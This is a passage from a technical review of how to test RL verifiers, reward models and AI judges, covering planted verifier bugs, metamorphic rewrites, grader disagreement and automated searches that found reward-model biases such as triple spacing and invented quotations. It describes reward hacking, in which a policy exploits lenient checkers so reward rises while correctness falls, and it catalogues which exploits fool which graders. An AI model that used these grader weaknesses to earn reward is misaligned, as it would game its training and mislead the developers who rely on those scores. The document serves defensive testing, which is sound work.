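6 × 7 = 42. Final answer: NUMBER
6 × 7 = 42. Final answer: 48
```

EXTRA is the recursive symbol, so the length limit applies to it. At the limit, the generator replaces it with nothing.

A loose verifier reads the numbers in a response from left to right and accepts the response as soon as one matches the correct answer. A strict verifier checks only the number after "Final answer:".

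| Response | Correct? | Loose verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 = 42. Final answer: 42 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 6 × 7 = 42. Final answer: 48 | no | accepts | rejects |
| 6 × 7 = 48. Or is it 36? Final answer: 48 | no | rejects | rejects |

We can tell that the middle response is a false positive without reading it, because a response is correct exactly when the NUMBER under FINAL is 42, and the generator sets that number. For a narrow task like this one, the grammar therefore also supplies the oracle.

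Swapping the two NUMBER subtrees in the middle response gives "6 × 7 = 48. Final answer: 42", which is correct if only the final answer counts. The loose verifier accepts both versions, though one of them must be wrong. Breaking a rule by leaving out FINAL gives "6 × 7 = 42." Whether a verifier should accept that depends on how strictly the task requires a marked answer, so the tester has to decide how strict to be before counting an acceptance as a false positive.

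The grammar also affects the false-positive rate, even when the verifier stays the same. Without any EXTRA, the grammar can produce six wrong responses, and the loose verifier accepts two of them (33%). With one EXTRA it accepts 10 of 18 (56%), and with two it accepts 38 of 54 (70%). A false-positive rate measured on generated responses therefore depends on the generator as well as the verifier, and a developer can't tell from it how often a real policy would trigger the bug.

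### Paired buggy and strict verifiers

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied the same kind of test to three families of verifier. The first checks answers to simple arithmetic questions, the second checks short Python functions, and the third checks tool calls, which are JSON requests that a model writes to operate other software. For each family, Ray wrote a buggy version and a strict version.

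| Verifier | Planted bug | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Math | takes the first number anywhere in the response | reads the marked final answer |
| Math | accepts an answer with no marker | requires "Final answer:" or a box |
| Math | ignores conflicting final answers | rejects them |
| Math | accepts a nearby wrong value | allows only a tiny numerical difference |
| JSON | checks only that the required fields exist | checks the tool's name and the values |
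| JSON | ignores unexpected fields | rejects them |
| JSON | keeps one value when a field appears twice | detects the duplicate |
| JSON | extracts an object from surrounding text | requires the object alone |
| Code | runs only the tests the model can see | runs hidden tests too |
| Code | accepts printed text that matches the answer | checks the value the function returns |
| Code | has no time limit | stops slow programs |

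These are plausible mistakes for a programmer in a hurry, and most need only a short check to fix.

Ray's generators are simpler than a recursive grammar. They fill in fixed templates, each designed around a kind of mistake. A template for a duplicate field produces duplicate fields, whereas a grammar could also put the duplicate inside an object with an unexpected field and surround the object with text. A later experiment adds one round that further mutates the successful cases. Ray doesn't use code coverage, although coverage would work on verifiers.

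In each of ten runs, Ray drew cases from a fixed pool and gave every case to both versions.

| Verifier | Cases per run | Wrong cases per run | False-positive rate, buggy | False-positive rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 200 | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

The zeros are limited evidence that the strict verifiers grade well. The JSON and code sets contain no correct responses, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero. The math set contains 80 correct responses per run, but Ray doesn't report how many of them the strict verifier rejected. Ray also wrote the strict versions to fix the bugs that the templates trigger, so a result much above zero would have been surprising.

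A smaller experiment does include correct programs. Ray wrote 20 candidate programs, four correct and 16 wrong, for four tasks in the style of the coding benchmark HumanEval. The buggy verifier accepted all 20, and the strict one accepted only the four correct programs. The sample is small, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys audits of real test suites, which have also found suites that accept wrong programs.

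### Which checks removed the false positives

Ray then added the strict checks one at a time, which gives developers a better idea of what to fix.

| Verifier | Check added | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Math | marked final answer | 100 → 28 |
| Math | conflicting answers | 28 → 28 |
| Math | tight numerical comparison | 28 → 0 |
| JSON | tool name | 437 → 374 |
| JSON | argument values | 374 → 187 |
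| JSON | unexpected fields | 187 → 124 |
| JSON | duplicate fields | 124 → 62 |
| JSON | object with no surrounding text | 62 → 0 |
| Code | returned value, not printed text | 55 → 26 |
| Code | hidden tests | 26 → 0 |
| Code | function name, then time limit | 0 → 0 |

Requiring a marked answer removed 72% of the math verifier's false positives. Checking argument values removed 43% of the false positives for JSON. For code, ignoring printed text removed 53% and hidden tests removed the other 47%.

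The order of the checks affects these shares. The check for conflicting answers removed nothing, but it might have removed some false positives if it had come before the check for a marker. The checks on the function name and the time limit might also have removed some if they had come earlier, but no false positives were left by the time they ran.

The shares also depend on how many cases of each kind Ray generated. Ray lists eight kinds of JSON mutation, and every count in the JSON rows is within one of a multiple of 62.5, which is an eighth of the 500 cases. It looks as though each kind supplied an eighth of the cases and each check removed one or more whole kinds. If so, the buggy verifier's rate of about seven eighths means it accepted seven of the eight kinds of mistake. That is useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't show which bug would matter most in training, because a policy might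 write unexpected fields constantly and never write a duplicate.

In the adaptive experiment, Ray first reworded the cases without changing the underlying mistake. The share of all cases that the buggy verifier accepted and the strict one rejected was 0.513 for math, 0.888 for JSON and 0.533 for code. The fuzzer then kept only those cases and mutated them again. After one round, the share was 1.000 in all three families.

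The fuzzer uses disagreement between the two verifiers as its feedback signal, much as AFL uses new coverage. This quickly fills the corpus with exploits but doesn't favor new kinds of exploit, so a fuzzer could reach 1.000 with hundreds of variations on one bug. Keeping only cases that both produce a disagreement and run new code in the buggy verifier would probably give more variety.

### The same cases on existing validators

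Ray also ran some of the cases on three validators with no planted bugs: math-verify, a widely used answer checker; a final-answer checker built on the algebra library SymPy; and jsonschema, which checks JSON against a description of the expected fields. The parse rate is the share of inputs that a validator could parse.

| Validator | Wrong cases accepted | Correct cases rejected | All cases accepted | Parse rate |
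|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 | 90% |
| SymPy checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 76% |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | no correct cases | 0 of 80 | 0% |

The jsonschema result doesn't measure how well jsonschema checks tool calls, because it parsed none of the 80 inputs. A program that rejected every input without reading it would also have a false-positive rate of zero. Anyone who reports a false-positive rate should therefore report the parse rate beside it.

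All ten of math-verify's false positives came from one template, in which the correct value appears in a sentence with no marked final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch between what math-verify accepts and what the strict rules require. That seems fair, because a teacher might well give such an answer full marks. It is a fault only if the developers meant to require a marked answer, perhaps to stop a policy from listing several numbers so that one might match.

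The SymPy checker accepted none of these cases. Acceptance fell from 50 cases to 40 because it rejected the ten false positives, and it still accepted all 40 correct responses. Its strictness therefore had no downside on this set, although Ray presents the drop in acceptance as one. Its lower parse rate suggests it may reject correct answers in less familiar formats, but the test set wasn't varied enough to show this.

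### What strictness costs

A larger test of the same trade-off does show a downside. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a period or turning a fraction into a decimal. This is metamorphic testing of the verifier. If the verifier rejects a rewritten answer, it has made an error, and no person has to confirm it.

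| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs that got a verdict | Accepted, among those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-step SymPy checker | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain setting | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

Xin scored each checker only on the formats it is meant to handle, so the four sets of inputs differ somewhat. Even so, math-verify rejected about a fifth of the equivalent answers in its default LaTeX setting. It had rejected none of Ray's 40 correct cases, probably because Ray's arithmetic questions were too simple to reveal the problem.

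The right-hand columns separate two kinds of failure that need different fixes. The SymPy checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and accepted all the rest. The string normalizer always returned a verdict, but it was sometimes wrong. In training, either failure means the policy gets no reward for a correct answer.

Much of this strictness serves no purpose. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in math-verify's LaTeX setting, and a period after the answer was enough to change the verdict. A developer can fix such errors, for example by accepting the period, without letting in more wrong answers.

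Xin also found a false positive that nobody had planted. When Xin added one to the correct answer, the SymPy checker rejected the result if the correct answer was below 10,000 and always accepted it from 10,000 up. The checker allows a relative error of 0.01%, and 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly that much. The string normalizer accepted more equivalent answers than any other checker, but it accepted none of these wrong ones. So a checker that accepts more equivalent answers doesn't always have more false positives.

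This bug also shows that the grammar limits which bugs a generator can find. A generator that draws its numbers only from 42, 48 and 36 would never find this one, however many responses it produced. A rule for NUMBER should include very large and very small values, negatives, fractions, and values just off the correct one.

Xin's rewrites don't occur equally often in practice, so the acceptance rates don't predict how many real answers a checker would reject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on real responses from several models, using GPT-4o to judge which were correct. On one strong model's responses, more than 99% of the answers that three rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models.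 So on ordinary responses, math checkers err mostly by being too strict, whereas the bugs Ray planted made checkers too lenient.

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by having a small language model recheck only the rejected answers. Together, the two checks accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the answers they accepted were still correct. However, language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with inputs such as empty characters or garbled text, so this fix can create a new way to cheat.

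### Simulated optimization

Ray's last experiments test whether something that seeks reward would find the planted bugs. They use two methods, neither of which has a neural policy. The first, template search, keeps the response templates that earn a high reward, mutates them and repeats. The second gives each template a number that determines how often it is chosen, and raises that number when the template earns a reward. The second method is a very small version of reinforcement learning. Neither method receives the strict verifier's verdict when the buggy verifier supplies the reward.

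| Method and task | Reward, buggy verifier | Correct, buggy verifier | Reward and correct, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template search, math | 0.967 | 0.154 | 0.762 |
| Template search, JSON | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.792 |
| Small policy, math | 0.972 | 0.169 | 0.906 |
| Small policy, JSON | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.916 |

With the buggy verifiers, reward stays near 1 while only 15% to 18% of the responses are correct. With the strict verifiers, 76% to 92% are correct. Reward matches correctness exactly in the strict runs, but this match is uninformative because "correct" here means that the strict verifier accepts the response.

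The low correctness may reflect the pool of templates more than the optimization. A buggy verifier gives the same reward to a correct response and to a wrong one that it accepts, so the reward doesn't favor the wrong one under either method. Suppose 20 templates pass the buggy verifier, and three of them are correct. An optimizer that learns only to avoid rejected templates will end with a reward of 1 and correctness of 15%. A real policy writes its own responses instead of choosing from a list, so how often it cheats depends on how often it happens to write a wrong response that passes, and on how hard the honest solution is.

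The query counts have a similar explanation. Ray measured how many responses a search must submit to a buggy verifier before it finds an exploit. Two were enough in 94 of 100 trials for math and 98 of 100 for JSON, and four were enough in every trial. If a share p of the pool consists of exploits, two random draws find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)²

This gives 94% when p is about 0.76 and 98% when p is about 0.86. Choosing at random from a pool made mostly of exploits would do as well as the search did. The strict verifiers yielded no exploits at any number of queries, but the strict verifier also defined what counted as an exploit.

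*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, given a faulty verifier that doesn't change during training. It also proves that what developers can observe during training is, in general, not enough to detect the wrong responses that the verifier accepts. These results are a stronger argument for testing verifiers before training than Ray's simulations are, but they don't show that fuzzing would find the errors that matter, which can only be tested by training a real model with a faulty verifier.

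Ray acknowledges most of these limits. The tasks are toys, the bugs are planted, and the strict verifier stands in for the truth. The last limit is the hardest to avoid outside the laboratory. Ray could write a strict verifier because the bugs were already known. A developer who could write such a verifier for a real task would normally use it as the grader, unless it was too slow or rejected too many correct answers. Where no such verifier exists, a grammar that labels its own responses or a rewrite that can't change the meaning is a more practical oracle. Xin's off-by-one result shows that this kind of test can find a bug nobody planted.

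## Rewritten responses as tests of learned reward models

For a narrow task, a grammar can produce responses that are wrong by construction, but no grammar can do this for essays, medical advice or conversation. Testers of reward models need another method for these, such as metamorphic relations. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that once a tester has defined a relation, they can apply it to any number of generated inputs.

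### Two relations between scores

Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Suppose an edit preserves the meaning of the prompt and of two responses, turning x, A and B into x′, A′ and B′. The ranking relation is

if r(x, A) > r(x, B), then r(x′, A′) > r(x′, B′).

If an edit instead makes A worse, producing A⁻, the damage relation is

r(x, A⁻) < r(x, A).

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.2. After a tester rewords both, the scores are 1.1 and 1.4. The gap falls from 0.8 to −0.3, and the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A falls from 69% to 43%. The reward model can't be right both times, so the tester can detect an error without knowing which response is better. Now suppose the tester replaces a correct date in A with a wrong one, and the score rises from 2.0 to 2.3. That breaks the damage relation, but to detect it the tester has to know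 that the edit made A worse.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) explain why they compare rankings rather than raw scores. Putting quotation marks around a response doesn't change its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a slightly lower score could be fair. If both responses being compared get quotation marks, the worse style should affect them equally and their ranking should stay the same.

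This makes the test more reliable but also causes it to miss more flaws. The reward model that scored triple-spaced text about 0.41 higher would often pass, since adding 0.41 to both scores doesn't change their ranking. In training, however, a policy can write one response with odd spacing and another without, and then only the first gets the bonus.

### Edits that should leave a ranking alone

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. The transformations fall into three families. Controlled transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a random web address. Naturalistic ones imitate noise, with paraphrases, typos and letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets. Targeted ones apply only to Python code, mathematics or safety. They tested ten models that were near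 the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were reward models, and three were language models trained to choose between two responses, which makes them closer to AI judges.

These results are for one of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The starting accuracy varies because each change applies to a different part of the benchmark.

| Change | Pairs ranked correctly, before → after |
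|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and responses | 91% → 92% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% |
| Prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places | 91% → 66% |
| Answer formats of right and wrong math solutions swapped | 95% → 73% |
| "# bad" after each line of right code, "# good" after each line of wrong code | 93% → 22% |
| Each piece of code followed by the other | 93% → 15% |

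Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The largest drop for any model, from 96% to 10%, came from the "bad" and "good" comments. One of the three judge-like models fell from 91% to 8% when a jailbreak prompt surrounded the user's request.

The largest drops are not the best evidence of a fault. Code labeled "# bad" on every line is arguably a worse response, and the edit does not change both responses in the same way. When Wu and colleagues added "# bad" to both, the model that had fallen to 10% fell only to 90%. The cipher also partly tests whether a reward model can decode a message.

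Swapping the answer formats is a more convincing test. In RewardBench's math pairs, every right solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading, so a reward model could do well by relying on the layout. Skywork fell to 73% after the swap, which suggests that it partly relied on layout. Another reward model, InternLM2-20B, was unaffected.

A drop in accuracy also undercounts violations, since some rankings change from wrong to right. Adding the comment "# bad" to both responses raised one reward model's accuracy from 70% to 91%, so at least a fifth of its rankings must have changed because of a comment that should have made no difference. A fuzzer that counted changed rankings would catch this without needing the benchmark's labels.

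To make a reward model more consistent, Wu and colleagues added a penalty during training. For a response y with human rating s and a machine-written paraphrase ỹ, training minimizes

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

With α = 10, a rating of 4, and scores of 3.5 for the response and 3.0 for its paraphrase, the loss is 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75, of which 2.5 comes from the difference between the two scores.

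| Part of benchmark | Original pairs, standard → penalized | Transformed pairs, standard → penalized | Drop, standard → penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 points |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 points |

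The drops shrank by about a quarter to a half, but partly because the penalized model started lower. On chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points because the model scored 4.3 points higher on transformed pairs and 3.1 points lower on the originals. On safety, it scored lower on both, so the smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that the safety results were worse because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. Training on paraphrases alone also helped with very different transformations. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings helped less than the penalty did.

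### Edits aimed at a known bias

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: the leader on RewardBench's successor, three others near the top, and an older model built on DeBERTa. Each edit in the paper targets one suspected bias.

For hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the added uncertainty. A reward model that can do the task should satisfy

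r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I).

A reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, and a wrong answer that admits doubt above one that doesn't. All five reward models instead preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged one. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

To test for flattery, researchers edit the prompt so that the user suggests a wrong answer, which shouldn't change which answer is right. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. With the suggestion added, the reward models favored the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of those questions.

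The length test used school math problems, each with a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a longer version of the correct one of about 477 words. The DeBERTa model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one more often when the correct one was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did so less often when the correct one was long, sometimes ranking a short wrong solution above it.

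Fein and colleagues also used the edited pairs to repair the reward model. They averaged the model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain answers, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and for some models the bias for an answer's position, with little loss of general accuracy. It didn't work for flattery, because removing harmful agreement with users also removed useful agreement.

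The ranking relation can't detect some faults, such as the hedging fault. If a reward model ranks a blunt wrong answer above a hedged correct one, faithful paraphrases of the two answers keep the bluntness and the hedge. The reward model then gives the same wrong ranking again and passes the test.

The damage relation has a different gap, because it checks only the direction of a score change and not its size. A reward model might subtract 0.2 for an arithmetic mistake and add 0.5 for a confident tone. The model passes the test because inserting the mistake lowers the score, but a policy that makes the mistake in a confident tone still scores 0.3 higher than one that answers correctly without that tone.

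### The same edits on AI judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool, built at the RAND Corporation, that makes both kinds of edit to test AI judges. The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. The judges scored student essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on responses from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The figures below are averages over the four judges.

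| Test | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Changed spacing or indentation (three versions) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite that should reverse the verdict | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of format hurt judges' performance more than changes of wording. The HarmBench results fit that conclusion, but on FORTRESS the paraphrases hurt performance more, and on the essays the judges did better on paraphrases than on unedited text. Dev and colleagues sampled only ten items from each of these benchmarks, so one item can move a judge's score by ten points.

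A more serious problem is that the percentages measure agreement with an expected label rather than consistency. A judge that gives an essay a 3 before and after a paraphrase satisfies the metamorphic relation even if the label is 4, but these percentages count both scores as failures. The repeated inputs are therefore the right baseline, and the low figure for essays is weak evidence about the effect of the edits.

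A fixed set of edits also can't suit every judge. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, give the example of adding relevant detail to a summary, which should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. They had an AI agent read each judge's instructions and write relations to match. For a toxicity judge, one test adds a belittling sentence with no swear words and requires

score after ≥ score before − ε,

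where the tolerance ε allows for a judge whose scores vary from run to run. Over five criteria, their tool produced 3.7 times as many validated groups of tests as RAND's. It also found faults in judges of toxicity and professionalism, where RAND's tool found none. On faithfulness to a source text, its ranking of 11 judge models had a correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels, against 0.10 for RAND's.

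### When the edit breaks the relation

A violation can mean either that the grader is wrong or that the edit did something the tester didn't intend. Some of reWordBench's examples show how easily the second happens. A transformation that converts text to speech and back changed the answer "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark", and "sharks" in the rival answer to "sharps". A reward model's preference between those two answers could reasonably change after such edits.

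Edits written by a language model tend to change several things at once. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked a model to improve or damage one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and leave the rest unchanged. They call the results imperfect approximations and note that length, for example, may change along with clarity. If a clearer answer is also longer and its score rises, the tester can't tell which change raised it. The effect of Fein and colleagues' hedging phrase is much easier to interpret because a template adds the same few words every time. The effect of their long math solutions is harder to interpret because a small language model wrote them and may have introduced mistakes or confusion that deserved a lower score.

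The studies checked their edits in different ways. Wu and colleagues used templates where they could. For three of the noisier transformations, they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a separate language model. A text that had lost the word "not" could well pass that threshold. They checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand.

Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write most of the edits and Gemini 3 Pro check them. When Gemini refused to process harmful text, GPT-4o mini checked its own work instead. Human reviewers then accepted every edit unchanged on three benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of transcripts of AI agents at work, they had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts into which the model was supposed to insert a violation.

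Ludwick and Hsiao separate three questions that the other checks mostly treat as one: whether the relation suits the judge's criterion, whether the text contains the intended edit, and whether the relation holds for this particular text. A test is valid only if all three answers are yes. If 90% of tests pass the first question, and 90% of the remaining tests pass each later one, about 73% of the tests are valid (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But a panel of AI judges answers the questions, so the panel may have the same blind spots as the judges under test.

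Bad edits, which accidentally change which response is better, can make up a much larger share of the failures a fuzzer saves than of all the edits it makes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are bad. The grader changes its ranking on 90% of those, as it should, and on 10% of the 950 good edits. The fuzzer then reports 45 + 95 = 140 faults, and 32% of them are false alarms. The share can be higher in practice. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, checked 937 violations by hand, on tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions, and found that at least about 40% were false alarms. A person therefore needs to read a sample of the failures, because bad edits would be much rarer in a sample of all the edits.

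Srivastava and colleagues also use a relation that requires no rewriting. They take two answers to one question and pair both with the same unrelated question. Since neither answer addresses the new question, the two should score about the same, and a large gap suggests that the reward model is rewarding something like length or style. They train reward models on these pairs, but a fuzzer could use them as tests.

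### Disagreement between graders

The other substitute for a crash is disagreement between models, which DeepXplore used to test image classifiers. Comparing graders this way doesn't require editing the response, so there is no risk of a bad paraphrase, but it works only if the graders make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI judges do. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

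k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, which is closer to what a reward model does, they were worth 2.0. Using models from different companies barely helped. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Given their error rates, that means Gemini was also wrong on about three-quarters of the items that Claude got wrong.

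Disagreement among the judges still helped locate errors. The majority verdict was wrong on about 280 of the 1,000 items, and the judges had disagreed on about 250 of those. But they also disagreed on about 430 items where the majority was right, so a tester would have had to review about 680 items to find those 250 errors. The judges were unanimous on the other 30 or so errors, so comparing their verdicts could not have exposed them.

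The judges share more of their errors on harder material. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 responses to harmful requests, all of which one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other safety judges did little better than guessing on a balanced selection, partly because it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

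The more useful finding for differential testing is that three of the judges were much less accurate when all the other judges were wrong. Their accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on those cases. When a verdict is yes or no, judges that are all wrong also agree, so most of these errors would produce no disagreement.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this happens. A judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer itself, particularly when the answer comes from a model by the same developer. Comparing different kinds of grader may help less than one would hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the language models it tested repeated nearly all of one specialized decision model's confident errors.

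Reward model researchers met the same problem with ensembles, which score each response with several reward models and combine the results. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles help limit the damage when a policy optimizes its reward too hard. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Averaging the scores can cancel a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that all the models share, such as overrating confident answers.

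Comparing reward models' rankings would reveal one of the biases that Fein and colleagues found but miss another. The DeBERTa model favored long solutions and several newer ones penalized them, so their rankings would differ. But all five preferred blunt wrong answers to hedged ones, so their rankings would agree on those pairs. Testers can catch this bias in each model separately by adding the hedge with a template, provided someone has thought of hedging. Researchers have begun to automate the search for biases that nobody has thought of.

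## Search experiments guided by the reward model's own score

A fuzzer for reward models can keep the mutation and selection loop but drop coverage, because the reward model's score already gives useful feedback. Suppose a good response scores 2.0 and a bad one scores 1.0. If a mutation raises the bad response's score to 1.4, the mutated response is closer to outranking the good one, so the fuzzer should store it, much as libFuzzer stored "H" on the way to "HI!". A new pattern of activations shows only that the response is unfamiliar, and the studies of language models gave little reason to think that unfamiliar inputs are much more likely to expose errors.

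But a search for high scores alone will often find good responses, because they score highly too. The search also needs something to keep the responses bad. Wang and colleagues use an AI judge, a method called REFORM uses a language model trained to write bad responses, and another called Adv-RM uses a second reward model. This addition becomes part of the oracle, so its mistakes can look like faults in the reward model being tested.

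### Mutating descriptions of biases

Wang and colleagues mutate descriptions of biases rather than individual responses. A description such as "Triple spaces between words" is easier for a developer to act on than a single odd response, and it applies to any number of prompts. For each of 20 topics, the search runs as follows:

1. Sample responses from six open language models and score them with the reward model.
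2. Show a language model several responses to the same prompt with their scores, and ask which features go with the scores. The scores are reversed, so the model thinks it is looking for features of poor responses. This should make it readier to name undesirable ones.
3. Have another language model rewrite responses to add each proposed feature, changing as little else as possible.
4. Score both versions with the reward model, and ask a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version is better.
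5. Keep the features that the reward model likes and the judge dislikes.
6. Ask a language model for four variations on each survivor, and go back to step 3.

Step 5 needs a measure of each grader's preference. Write y₁ for a response with feature A and y₀ for the same response without it. The reward model's bias strength is

R(A) = average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)] over all prompts and pairs.

A judge only picks a winner, so its bias strength is a win rate:

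J(A) is the average of j(x, y₁, y₀), where j is 1 if the judge prefers y₁, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers y₀.

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. Suppose adding a feature to four responses changes their scores by 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.7. R(A) is the average change, 0.5. If the judge prefers the edited version once, ties once and prefers the original twice, J(A) is 1.5/4, or 0.375, because a tie counts as half. The feature is therefore a bias.

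Wang and colleagues also describe a definition that doesn't involve rewriting, which compares the average score of responses that happen to have the feature with the average of those that don't. They don't use it because rare features hardly ever appear in sampled responses. It would also confuse the feature's effect with the effects of anything that tends to accompany it.

The search has two goals, so there is no single best candidate. It first removes some candidates with the lowest R(A) and some with the highest J(A). From the rest, it keeps those nearest the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.

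### Where the triple spaces came from

The triple-spacing bias took four rounds to appear, counting the initial proposals as round 0. One of the sampled responses about politics contained a typo, which led the language model to propose typing errors as a feature.

| Round | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
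| 2 | extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized typos, as it should, and penalized doubled words even more, so the score didn't climb steadily as it did from "H" to "HI!". A greedy search that kept only features with rising scores would have stopped there. The line probably survived because the judge rated both features as so undesirable that few candidates could exceed them on that measure. AFL similarly benefited from storing many inputs instead of only the best one.

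The last step also lowered R(A), from 0.91 to 0.41, but made the judge's verdict nearly unanimous. Each round used a different batch of prompts, so small changes between rounds may be noise. On new prompts about politics, triple spaces raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27 on average, depending on which model did the rewriting.

The bias depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the average score by 2.37 when users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, but lowered it by 3.68 when they asked for a workplace email. The average change was positive on 13 of the 20 topics and negative on the other seven. A tester who tried the edit only on emails and Python questions would have concluded that the reward model penalizes bad spacing.

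### Seventeen candidates and ten biases

The search on Skywork-V2-8B produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. By then Wang and colleagues had removed duplicates by hand, along with features they didn't consider undesirable. They then tested the candidates on unseen prompts with three rewriters: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Ten candidates were statistically significant for both graders, meaning that the reward model clearly liked them and the judge clearly disliked them. These are seven of the ten, with the range over the three rewriters:

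| Feature added | Average change in score | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a named official, with no citation | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" from interactions | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Triple spaces | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Explanations of terms in parentheses | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
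| Encouragement to document observations | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Common mistakes that lead to getting caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

The quotations are the most worrying of these. The users had asked about events that never happened, and the rewriters made up officials' statements about them. Wang and colleagues then wrote and tested a broader feature, adding specific but false details about the invented event. These details raised the score by 2.52, but the judge preferred the responses containing them only 16% of the time. The search had therefore found a special case of a more general fault, which the researchers had to identify themselves.

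Other items on the list are debatable. In one example, a user insists that aircraft trails are a cover for population control, and the original response is "I can't help with that." The edited version adds that the user could speak to a professional if the topic is causing distress. The judge usually rated responses lower when they included this kind of addition, but the shorter refusal isn't clearly better.

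The evidence for the last two rows of the table is weaker than their significance suggests. A feature passed if each grader's preference was significant with at least two of the three rewriters, but those two could differ between graders. For both features, the reward model's preference was clear with GPT-5 mini and Claude, and the judge's dislike was clear with GPT-5 mini and Grok, so only GPT-5 mini's edits clearly showed a bias by both measures.

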